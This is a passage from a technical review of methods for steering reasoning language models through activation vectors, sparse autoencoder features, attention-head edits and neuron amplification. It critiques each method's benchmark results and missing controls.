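The control also casts doubt on their explanation. Filtering makes the signal about 5.4 times stronger, but averaging 36 activations instead of 541 leaves √(541/36), or about 3.9, times as much random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio should therefore improve by a factor of only about 1.4. If random noise were SEAL's main problem, the random sets of 36 should have done worse than the full set, but they didn't. The unstable boundaries more likely share some consistent difference from execution steps, which averaging cannot remove. For instance, boundaries tend to occur at harder points in a problem, as Zhuang and colleagues point out.

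### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A difference of means picks up everything that separates two sets of activations. To isolate one behaviour, some researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions called features:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each f is a feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on activations of 4,096 numbers, and allowed only 50 features to be active at a time. The hope is that each feature then stands for a single concept. Earlier attempts to steer with such features had mixed results, according to *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods.

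The few useful features are hard to find among tens of thousands. Fang and colleagues' method, SAE-Steering, finds them in two stages for each of five strategies: understanding the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method, and reasoning from a hypothesis. One of the researchers collected 50 example passages per strategy and picked keywords from the most frequent words. The keywords for backtracking are "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back".

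The first stage multiplies each feature by the matrix that turns activations into logits, which shows how much the feature raises or lowers each token's score. A feature is kept if at least two of the ten tokens it raises most are keywords for the strategy and it raises each of them by more than a threshold. This left 143 features for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 357 for Qwen3-8B, under 1% of the total.

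The second stage tests each remaining feature. The model continues each of 50 partial responses to old competition problems twice, writing 512 tokens with the feature added and 512 without. GPT-4o judges whether the steered text shows the strategy more clearly. Control effectiveness is the fraction of cases in which it does, and the feature with the highest fraction becomes the steering vector. The researchers set the steering strength as high as they could without causing repetition.

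The final test used 200 responses to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and 200 responses to GPQA questions, with three language models voting as judges. The judges agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. Logit Boosting directly raises the scores of the keywords, Think Intervention inserts a written instruction into the trace, and Vector Steering is the difference-of-means method of Venhoff and colleagues.

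| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Boosting | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Think Intervention | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Vector Steering | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SAE-Steering | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Fang and colleagues report an improvement of more than 15% over existing methods. Their table shows gains of 14 and 15 percentage points over Vector Steering, the strongest baseline.

The right baseline for these scores is what a vector unrelated to the strategy would score, not zero. The judges count how often the strategy appears in each text, and the intervention succeeds if the count goes up. An unrelated vector would also change the text, and the count would sometimes rise by chance. If the count stayed the same in 30% of cases and otherwise rose or fell equally often, an unrelated vector would score 0.35. Logit Boosting's 0.41 may therefore be close to no control. A matched random control would settle this, but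 the comparison does not include one.

The paper's 7-point gain in accuracy is in the share of wrong responses that the models corrected. Fang and colleagues collected wrong responses to MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA, appended "wait" to the reasoning, and let the model continue under steering. A separate small network, trained on about 4,900 problems, chose which of 15 features to add. They compared this with Budget Forcing, the method from *s1* that only appends "Wait". On MATH-500, the Llama model corrected 33% of its wrong responses with SAE-Steering and 21% with Budget Forcing. Averaged over two models and three datasets, SAE-Steering's correction rate was 7 points higher than Budget Forcing's and 5 points higher than Vector Steering's.

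Those are percentages of wrong answers. The Llama model had given 495 wrong responses out of 4,000 on MATH-500, so correcting another 12% of them would raise its overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. Even that gain would require knowing which answers were wrong, and the experiment did not test how many correct answers the same treatment would make wrong. Budget Forcing also has no equivalent of the trained network, so the features may not account for all of the improvement.

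The researchers also tried subtracting the feature for verifying by another method. On AIME 2024, the Llama model then verified 9 times per response instead of 13, and its traces shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 12,000. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

### Whether new wording means new computation

All these methods rely on a link between the wording of a step and what the model computes. In one sense the link is certain, because each token a model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. A model that has just written "Alternatively" will probably try something else. Researchers usually make the stronger claim that their vector or feature represents the reasoning operation itself, and that the wording results from it.

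One way to test the stronger claim is to change only the words. Chen and colleagues compared SEAL with a penalty on the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". With greedy decoding, the penalty raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 9.6 points, and SEAL raised it by 11.0. With sampling, the gains were 0.4 and 1.7 points. For QwQ-32B, the two methods scored within half a point of each other and used almost the same number of tokens. Suppressing a few words therefore gives some of SEAL's benefit, and sometimes most of it. But the penalty also led models to express reflections and transitions in other words. Those words became rarer under SEAL, so its vector affects more than a handful of tokens.

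Fang and colleagues similarly argue that their features encode deeper concepts than keywords. In one example, the model is testing values of m one after another. When they boost the word "another", the model writes that it will check "m=another value" and continues as before. When they add the feature instead, it writes "Alternatively, maybe I can think of another approach".

The main experiments can't support this claim, because they steer the last layer. If the vector is added to that layer's output, as the description implies, no later layer processes it and attention heads at later tokens have no access to it. It can only shift the next token's logits, by an amount that is fixed for each vocabulary item apart from a final rescaling. This may well work better than boosting four or five keywords, since it can both raise "Alternatively" and lower its competitors, but it is still an intervention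 on word choice. A further test on Qwen3-8B found similar control from layers beyond the 20th, most of which are followed by layers that can process the change. That result is more relevant to the claim, though it was again measured by what the judges saw in the text.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to expect sparse autoencoders to capture wording more readily than reasoning. Suppose that reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", which adds a component of 3 along one direction. The reasoning varies from text to text and adds 0.3 along each of 100 other directions. Both parts have the same total length, 3. A common way to enforce sparsity shrinks every component by a fixed amount, say 0.5, and sets any component smaller than that to zero. This reduces the cue to 2.5 and all 100 reasoning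 components to zero.

They then tested features that were much more active on reasoning text than on ordinary web text, taking the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the words most associated with a feature into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of them. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share was 77% on one dataset and 59% on the other, including weak responses. For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not, so none of the 248 passed as a reasoning feature.

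This is strong evidence against inferring a feature's meaning from the texts that activate it. It applies less directly to SAE-Steering, which selects features by their effect on the output. Fang and colleagues found that 61% of their first-stage features controlled the Llama model's strategy, compared with 33% of those chosen by activation. But their first stage looks for features that promote keywords, the sort Ma and colleagues warn about. Ma and colleagues also apply a strict standard, and they allow that reasoning may be spread across many features. When they steered Gemma-3-12B with three of their candidates, none improved accuracy, and one cut the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. They tried only one nonzero strength, which may have been too high.

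There is evidence that these steps reflect real changes inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations partway through the trace. They used the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which are far larger than the models in the steering experiments. On easy questions, the probe could often identify the answer long before the text indicated it. But backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially. If the model were only imitating the style of reflection, these steps would probably also be common in responses where the prediction stayed stable.

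But the association is between whole responses, so hard questions could produce both more changes of answer and more backtracking without either causing the other. When Boppana and colleagues checked whether the two happened at the same point in the trace, the results were inconsistent. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark for moments of sudden insight, cites other studies in which steps that look like reflection or self-checking were sometimes decorative.

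Researchers could combine the two lines of work by subtracting a backtracking vector while using a probe to track the answer the model is likely to give. If the probe's prediction stops shifting, the vector acts on the revision itself. If the prediction still shifts but the model no longer writes "Wait", steering has removed only the words that announce the revision.

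## Attention heads that carry reasoning behaviour

After finding a direction in the residual stream, researchers still need to identify which parts of the model produce it. Attention heads add their outputs to the stream separately, so researchers can measure how much each head contributes to the direction and change only a few of them. Heads are natural candidates for controlling reasoning because checking or abandoning an earlier step requires access to that step, which attention provides.

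### Heads that write towards short reasoning

Most work on trace length aims to shorten traces. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) instead tried to prevent overly short ones, after noticing that R1-Distill models sometimes write only a brief trace and then get an easy problem wrong.

They collected a model's responses to 1,000 GSM8K training problems and kept two groups, one with traces over 1,000 tokens and one with traces under 100. They ran each problem and its trace through the model again, averaged the activations over the tokens of the trace, and then averaged over the traces in each group:

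v = average over long traces − average over short traces

This gives one vector after each layer's attention part and another after its MLP part. Like the direction built from difficulty levels, these vectors come from comparing different problems, so they may capture difficulty as well as length.

In an earlier version of the paper, Sun and colleagues added v at every layer, at strengths from −0.08 to 0.08. Positive strengths lengthened the traces of all three models tested, and negative strengths shortened them. On 200 GSM8K problems, lengthening the traces raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10% and also helped the 14-billion-parameter model, but it lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10%. Shortening them lowered accuracy in all three. On 140 of the hardest MATH problems, shortening again lowered accuracy, while lengthening had no consistent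 benefit. When they steered one layer at a time, the middle layers had the largest effects.

To find the heads behind these effects, they averaged each head's output over the tokens of the short traces and measured how much of it pointed towards short reasoning:

score = (average output in short traces) · (−v)

with v scaled to length one. Only a few heads scored highly, and they clustered in the middle layers.

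The score can pick the wrong heads because it leaves out the long traces. Suppose one head pushes 2 units towards short reasoning in every trace, while another pushes 1 unit towards short reasoning in short traces and 1 unit towards long reasoning in long ones. The first head gets the higher score, but only the second head's output varies with length. Subtracting each head's average output in long traces would correct this.

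The edit itself changes the model's weights, so nobody has to intervene while the model is running. Each head has a matrix W, the output projection, which turns the head's result into the vector it adds to the stream. That vector is always a weighted sum of the rows of W. The edit replaces W as follows:

W ← W(I − vvᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, and vvᵀ gives the part of a vector that lies along v. The formula removes that part from each row, just as ablation removes it from an activation. The head can then no longer move the residual stream along v, although other heads and the MLPs still can. Since vvᵀ is the same for v and −v, the edit also removes anything the head would have added towards long reasoning.

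The published version edits about 4% of the heads and changes 0.2% of the model's parameters. In the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 48 layers of 40 heads, 4% is about 77 heads. Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 6.39% on short responses and 3.34% overall. The earlier version edited about 2% of the heads, and its reported gains were smaller.

### What the edit changed

The researchers posted their edited models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The page for the largest, *ThinkEdit-deepseek-qwen-32b*, gives results for four R1-Distill models with 4% of heads edited. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the edit. The second column covers multiple-choice questions in elementary mathematics from the MMLU test, and the last covers only the 5% of responses with the shortest traces.

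| Model | GSM8K | MMLU elementary | MATH-500 | MATH-500, shortest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 92.97 → 95.25 | 95.93 → 98.02 | 91.62 → 91.60 | 86.40 → 92.00 |
| Qwen-14B | 90.80 → 93.78 | 95.08 → 96.56 | 91.48 → 91.92 | 86.40 → 91.20 |
| Llama-8B | 82.26 → 89.44 | 96.01 → 96.19 | 87.26 → 88.06 | 82.00 → 92.80 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 79.15 → 84.56 | 68.52 → 90.66 | 82.22 → 82.24 | 82.40 → 90.80 |

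The page also covers the easiest and hardest levels of MATH, where no score changed by more than a point. The average gain over all five benchmarks and four models is 2.4 points, less than the 3.34 in the published abstract. Nearly half of that gain comes from one result, the smallest model's 22-point gain on the MMLU questions. When Sun and colleagues examined a similar gain in the earlier version, they found that the unedited model sometimes wrote its own answer instead of choosing one of the options. Much of the improvement may therefore come from following the format.

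The GSM8K gains are also hard to interpret. The unedited Llama model scored lower on GSM8K's grade-school problems than on MATH-500, which is much harder. Azizi and colleagues measured 89.1% on GSM8K for the same model without any edit. Sun and colleagues reached almost exactly that score only after editing, but they left out the usual instruction to reason step by step, which may explain their low starting point. If so, adding that instruction to the prompt might achieve much of what the edit does.

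The last column doesn't compare the same responses before and after. If a wrong answer's trace gets longer, the response can leave the shortest 5% and still be wrong. This may be how the 32-billion-parameter model gained 5.6 points on its shortest MATH-500 responses without improving overall. The Llama model's figures for short responses are also identical to those in the earlier version, which edited half as many heads, so they were probably carried over from it.

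Short reasoning was a less widespread problem than the paper suggests. Before the edit, the shortest 5% of responses were less accurate than the model's average in only 7 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, the shortest responses were more accurate than average for every model.

The edit does seem to act mainly on short traces. In the earlier version, the shortest 5% of the 14-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 traces grew from 199 tokens to 270, while its traces overall grew by 3.5%. The smallest model's average trace became 6.7% shorter, which is possible because the edit removes pushes toward both shorter and longer traces. But those experiments had no matched control, such as applying the same edit to randomly chosen heads or removing a random direction from the same heads, so we can't tell how much of the benefit depends on the heads that the score selected.

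### CREST: heads that distinguish reflection from calculation

In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for heads involved in verification and backtracking. Their method, CREST, finds these heads in advance and changes their outputs during generation, without editing the model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues split traces from 500 problems at blank lines and labelled the steps by keyword, as SEAL does. Steps with a keyword count as non-linear and all others as linear, so verification and backtracking share one label. For every head, they recorded the activation at the blank line ending each step and trained a linear probe to predict the step's label. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the probes for some heads were over 85% accurate, while probes on randomly sampled tokens did little better than chance. They call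 the heads with the most accurate probes cognitive heads, and found more of them in deeper layers.

The blank line comes after the keyword, so a head could do well on this test by attending to the word "Wait" and copying it. High accuracy shows that a head carries information about the kind of step the model has just written, but not that it helps produce such steps.

Intervening on the heads gives better evidence. Zhang and colleagues computed each head's average activation over non-linear steps, then subtracted a multiple of it from the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes after every step. They tested this on 100 MATH-500 problems, where the model averaged 22.8 steps without intervention. The number of non-linear steps changed with the steering strength, but the number of steps stayed largely the same when they did this to the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes. On one problem,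 suppression shortened the solution from 17 steps to 12 and amplification lengthened it to 45. The model answered correctly each time.

This control rules out the idea that disturbing any 7% of heads would have the same effect. But the most accurate heads tend to lie in later layers, so the least accurate ones probably lie in earlier layers. Random heads from the same layers as the most accurate ones would have been a fairer comparison.

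### Rotating instead of subtracting

The final version of CREST has no steering strength to tune. After each step, it removes the part of the head's activation x that lies along the head's own vector v, then stretches the remainder r back to the original length:

r = x − (x·v)v

x′ = (‖x‖ / ‖r‖) r

This rotates the activation until it is perpendicular to v. The formula assumes v has length one. If x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then r is (0, 4) and x′ is (0, 5). The second component has grown by a quarter. So CREST amplifies whatever else the head was computing, and does so more when a larger share of the activation lay along v.

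This side effect could be large because v is an average over non-linear steps rather than a difference between the two kinds of step. It therefore includes whatever the head normally produces at a blank line. Zhang and colleagues filter v to keep only the directions in which the layer's activations vary most. That should remove some of the constant part, but those directions may be unrelated to reflection.

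The next table shows accuracy and average tokens with and without CREST on AIME problems.

| Model | 2025 accuracy (%) | 2025 tokens | 2022–24 accuracy (%) | 2022–24 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.0 → 20.3 | 15,986 → 12,393 | 18.0 → 20.2 | 17,052 → 13,407 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.5 → 43.5 | 12,114 → 8,058 | 44.0 → 44.0 | 13,692 → 9,471 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.7 → 61.0 | 12,747 → 10,274 | 64.0 → 64.0 | 11,465 → 9,730 |
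| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0 → 56.7 | 22,930 → 17,665 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 22,207 → 20,455 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.3 → 73.3 | 15,936 → 14,568 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 15,292 → 13,973 |

The token savings of 8% to 33% are more convincing than the accuracy gains. A gain of 3.3 points on AIME 2025 amounts to one more problem solved. The paper also gives a second result for the smallest model on that contest, a rise from 20.0% to 30.0%, so the model's scores can differ by several points between runs. The headline gain of 17.5 points comes from the same model solving seven more of the 40 competition problems in AMC23.

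On MATH-500, changing the heads with CREST raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 91.6% to 92.4% and cut its average output from 4,020 tokens to 2,661. A simpler method, penalising words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", also reached 92.4% but cut the average only to 3,173 tokens, about 60% of the reduction CREST achieved.

CREST also improved scores outside mathematics, although Zhang and colleagues built its vectors from mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 66.5% to 73.1% with no change in output length. The 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model rose from 32.3% to 40.9% on GPQA. That starting score looks too low, since Sheng and colleagues measured 55.8% for the same model without steering. Part of the gain may come from repairing a fault in the baseline run.

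CREST worked best when it steered about 38% of all heads. Zhang and colleagues found this on AIME 2022–24, which is also in their test results, and then used the same share everywhere. It is hard to call over a third of a model's heads a specialised group. If steering that many works better than steering the top few percent, information about reflection is probably spread widely across the model.

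GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. CREST leaves the router and experts unchanged, so its results for these models concern only attention heads. A researcher could also try to control reasoning by changing how much weight the router gives to particular experts.

### How heads emerge during training

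Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared models before and after reasoning training to see which attention heads become active. They used circuit analysis, which treats a model as a network of heads and MLPs and is used to find the small set of connections that produce a behaviour.

For each problem, they prepared two versions of the text. One continued with an opening typical of a reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the other with an opening typical of the base model, such as "To determine". They then scored every connection:

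score = (change in the sender's output between the two texts) · (average sensitivity of the predictions to that change)

The connections with the highest scores form the circuit. A head counts as emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

Fine-tuning on written reasoning traces added many attention heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way and rebuilt the circuit every 100 steps. About half of the new heads had appeared by step 100. Most were in the middle and later layers, although a small Llama model gained them in the early and middle layers. In the R1-Distill models, the circuit kept about two thirds of the base model's heads and gained many new ones.

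Reinforcement learning produced a less stable pattern. Park and colleagues used GRPO, which samples several answers to a problem and reinforces the better ones. The number of newly active heads rose and fell with the reward, and many of the early ones later dropped out. The final set was small and overlapped little with the heads from fine-tuning. The researchers interpret this as a search that keeps heads only while they help earn reward.

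The circuit includes only the top-scoring connections, and this cut-off could produce some of the same pattern. A head near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit after a tiny change in its score. Fine-tuning gave a stable set of heads under the same procedure, which suggests that the cut-off isn't the whole explanation. But fine-tuning may change the weights more, which would put its heads' scores well above the cut-off. Another difficulty is that the two openings in the chosen texts differ mainly in style, so some heads in the circuit may be responsible for starting with "Okay, so" and play little part in solving the problem.

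Some models let the user switch the reasoning trace on or off. Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only when thinking was on. Switching it off activated many additional heads, which they interpret as compensation for the missing trace. This is plausible, because a model that answers directly has only a few tokens in which to do what it could otherwise write out. Disabling or weakening the additional heads could improve performance for a time, but these heads became important when the model had more attempts at each problem.

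Switching thinking on or off may still change the model's internal computation, even if no heads are dedicated to thinking. The same weights serve both modes, and the method detects only heads that enter or leave the circuit. It would miss heads that are active in both modes, even if their outputs differed greatly between the two.

### What happens when researchers remove heads

To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of 5 to 10 of them to zero. For comparison, they did the same to heads found only in the base model's circuit and to heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent for two R1-Distill-Qwen models.

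| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | base model | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | base model | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
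| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score. But removing the base model's heads did more damage on GPQA and AMC, and removing the TriviaQA heads destroyed performance. So the emergent heads help this model, but they are no more important for hard problems than the other heads.

In the larger model, removing the emergent heads improved three of the four scores. Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads can confuse the model. Chance is a simpler explanation for the AIME 2024 gains, since all three removals raised that score by 10 to 13 points. Sheng and colleagues measured 50.4% for the same model with eight attempts per problem, so Park and colleagues' 40.0% baseline probably came from an unlucky run.

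In the model the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, removing about 10 emergent heads sharply lowered scores on every benchmark, often to near zero. The TriviaQA result weakens this as evidence for reasoning heads, because removing heads selected for general-knowledge questions also ruined performance on mathematics. Setting a head's output to zero removes both the information it carries about the current text and its average output, which later layers adapted to during training. Replacing the output with its average would keep that constant part and give a cleaner test.

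Scaling the heads' outputs also gave mixed results. Park and colleagues did this in the base model, using the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. Multiplying the outputs by 1.3 raised accuracy on MATH problems from 56% to 60% but lowered it on AIME 2024 and AMC. Halving them raised the MATH score more, to 63%, and the AMC score from 38.5% to 42.1%, but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems to one. The improvement on two of the three benchmarks when the heads were weakened suggests that they do not supply reasoning ability in general.

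Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose heads by where they attend rather than by their effect on the output. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to generate one correct and one incorrect trace for each of 10 difficult MATH problems. For every head, they measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread this attention fairly evenly, while others, which they call receiver heads, concentrate it on a few sentences. Heads that showed more of this concentration when measured on half of the problems also tended to show more on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67.

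Receiver heads mostly attend to sentences that state plans, express uncertainty or check earlier work, and attend little to routine calculation. They also tend to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 among the top 16, compared with 0.45 among randomly selected heads. Part of this agreement is therefore common to attention heads in general.

Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing heads at random, so the harm was not just the effect of losing any heads. This supports the view that the model relies on receiver heads to refer back to particular sentences, such as its plan. It does not show that these heads do the reasoning, because a model without access to its plan would fail even if every later calculation still worked. The sentences they attend to are also only modestly more influential than others. Bogdan and colleagues resampled traces to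 measure how much each sentence affected later ones, and found a correlation of 0.22 between this effect and receiver-head attention.

ThinkEdit, CREST and *Thinking Sparks!* all searched R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for heads linked to reasoning, and found them in different layers. ThinkEdit's heads cluster in the middle layers, CREST's are more common in the deeper ones, and the heads that *Thinking Sparks!* attributes to distillation lie mostly in the early and middle layers. Each search finds heads that meet its own criterion, whether that is writing along a length direction, distinguishing steps that contain "Wait", or favouring a certain opening. If reasoning were located in one set of heads, the searches should have found roughly the same set. The experiments give good evidence that changing such heads can alter how long a model reasons and how often it reflects, but they have not located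 a part of the model that does the reasoning.

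## Strengthening reasoning by amplification

ThinkEdit raised accuracy by removing a push towards short reasoning. Other researchers amplify a component or add a vector, and in some experiments the model then solves many more problems. Such an intervention could add an ability the model lacked or draw out one it had but rarely used.

Repeated sampling can help show whether an intervention adds a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 100 attempts and an intervention raises this to 60, the model could already solve it and now does so more often. If the model had failed all of several thousand attempts, a success after the intervention would be better evidence of a new ability. The usual measure is pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The size of the intervention gives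 less direct evidence. A single word or a handful of vectors can't contain much mathematical skill, so if one of them produces a large gain, most of the skill must already have been in the model.

### Amplifying neurons after "Wait"

In *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) amplified individual neurons in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no later training in long reasoning. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that an MLP computes from a token's vector. The MLP multiplies each neuron's output direction by that neuron's value, then adds the results together. Multiplying a neuron's value by 1.4 therefore makes its contribution to the residual stream 40% larger.

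To choose the neurons, they generated responses to 2,000 MATH training problems with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They matched correct responses of over 1,000 tokens that contained phrases such as "let me double check" with wrong responses of under 1,000 tokens that didn't, which gave 160 pairs. They ran both responses in each pair through a model, averaged the difference in each neuron's value, and kept the 150 neurons with the largest differences. In a related analysis, more than half of the neurons with large differences were in the last layer.

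We can't tell from this rule what the neurons respond to. The two groups differ in length, reflection and correctness, and probably also in which model wrote them, since only the distilled model had learned to reason at length.

The neuron with the largest difference was mostly near zero, but its value jumped after the word "wait" and then faded. Zhao and colleagues imitated this pattern. If A is a neuron's value and t is the number of tokens since "wait", the new value is

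A′ = A(1 + αf(t)), with f(t) = 0.17 − 0.033 log(t − 0.997)

These constants are for Qwen2.5-7B. With an α of 4 and natural logarithms, the method multiplies the neurons' values by about 2.4 at the first token, 1.7 at the second, 1.4 at the tenth and 1.2 at the fiftieth. It also inserts "wait" at the start of a sentence if the previous sentence contained at least five digits, then doesn't insert another for four sentences.

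The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH-500. Constant amplification multiplies the same neurons by a fixed factor.

| Intervention | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Inserting "wait" | 30.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| Constant amplification | 28.6 | 69.2 | 64.2 |
| "Wait" and constant amplification | 29.2 | 66.4 | 62.6 |
| "Wait" and fading amplification | 31.2 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

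Only the full method raised accuracy, by 2, 14 and 40 problems out of 500. Inserting "wait" alone lowered it, one of several cases in which more reasoning does harm. The frequency of reflection doesn't explain the gains. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 90% of responses contained reflection whether the amplification faded or stayed constant, yet accuracy differed by 13.4 points. The fading schedule may help by leaving most of the calculation undisturbed, but a poorly chosen factor may also have lowered the constant version's accuracy. In a preliminary analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that constant amplification with "wait" significantly improved accuracy on MATH, the opposite of the result in the table. The comparison also lacks a control that applies the fading schedule to randomly chosen neurons.

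The full method produced more reflection but not long reasoning. The average response from Qwen2.5-7B grew from 328 tokens to 369, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size, averages over 3,000 on this benchmark. Zhao and colleagues got much longer responses only when they fine-tuned a model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 817 worked examples. They updated 1.51% of its parameters, including a module that learns how strongly to amplify 100 neurons in the last layer. The fine-tuned model averaged 3,754 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 90.2%, compared with 91.6% when they trained every weight.

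The method also depends on what a model already computes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the tracked neuron's activation stayed near zero almost throughout, so there was almost nothing to amplify. Training on short answers may have suppressed it.

### Steering a base model with a reasoning model's help

A base model might be able to check a result or change its approach but fail to do so at the right time. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using a reasoning model to determine when to steer a base model.

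They first sorted 430,122 sentences from reasoning traces into kinds of step, using a sparse autoencoder with so few features (5 to 50) that it works as a clustering method. For each kind, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to write the sentence the reasoning model wrote at the same point. They also trained a general vector on randomly chosen traces to capture what the traces have in common, such as first-person writing.

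As the base model generates text, the reasoning model processes it. At each token, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activations to detect which kind of step should come next. If it detects one, the software adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, trying several strengths and several spans of recent tokens. These settings may produce different next tokens, and the software keeps the one with the highest probability under the reasoning model.

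They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH-500 from the October 2025 version of the paper.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% |
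| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

The headline figure of 91% comes from the last row, where the hybrid steered 12% of tokens. QwQ-32B learned through reinforcement learning, while the R1-Distill models learned by imitating R1's traces. The last two rows use the same base model, so the type of training may matter as well as model size. Imitation may teach things the base model didn't know, while reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already produces at least sometimes. But one pair of models trained by reinforcement learning is too little evidence for a general claim, and the same base model scored 59.4% in one row and 63.4% in the other. On GSM8K, most base models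 were already within four points of the reasoning model, so the recovery percentages there depend on small differences.

Venhoff and colleagues then removed parts of the hybrid with QwQ-32B. The hybrid scored 76.8% with only the general vector, closing 58% of the gap, and 77.8% with a randomly chosen category at each token, closing 63%. So 13.4 points of the hybrid's 21-point gain came from a vector that makes text resemble a reasoning trace. Another 6.6 points, nearly a third of the gain, depended on the reasoning model choosing the right category at the right time.

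The reasoning model's full contribution is probably larger, because it also chooses among the candidate tokens. As Venhoff and colleagues describe them, none of the variants removes that choice. They argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to supply the right tokens for hundreds of different problems. This is a fair point about the vectors, but the reasoning model helps select about one token in eight after processing all the preceding text. A control could let the reasoning model choose among the base model's own likely tokens at the same positions, without any vectors.

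A third variant replaced the trained vectors with random ones and scored 77.2%, almost the same as the general vector alone. But these random vectors had length one. If the trained vectors are much longer, the random ones may have changed hardly any tokens, and the test isn't a matched control.

### Vectors trained by reward

Steering can also work without using a reasoning model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, added one vector after each layer and trained only these vectors, using reinforcement learning with 16 attempts at each problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Both trained versions used sampling.

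| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, sampling | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Original model, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| A trained vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

When the baseline is the original model under sampling, the vectors achieved 97% of full training's gain in Qwen and 96% in Llama. This baseline inflates both gains, because switching the untrained model to greedy decoding closes 36% of the same gap in Qwen and 67% in Llama. Much of training's effect, especially in Llama, may therefore come from concentrating probability on tokens that the model already preferred.

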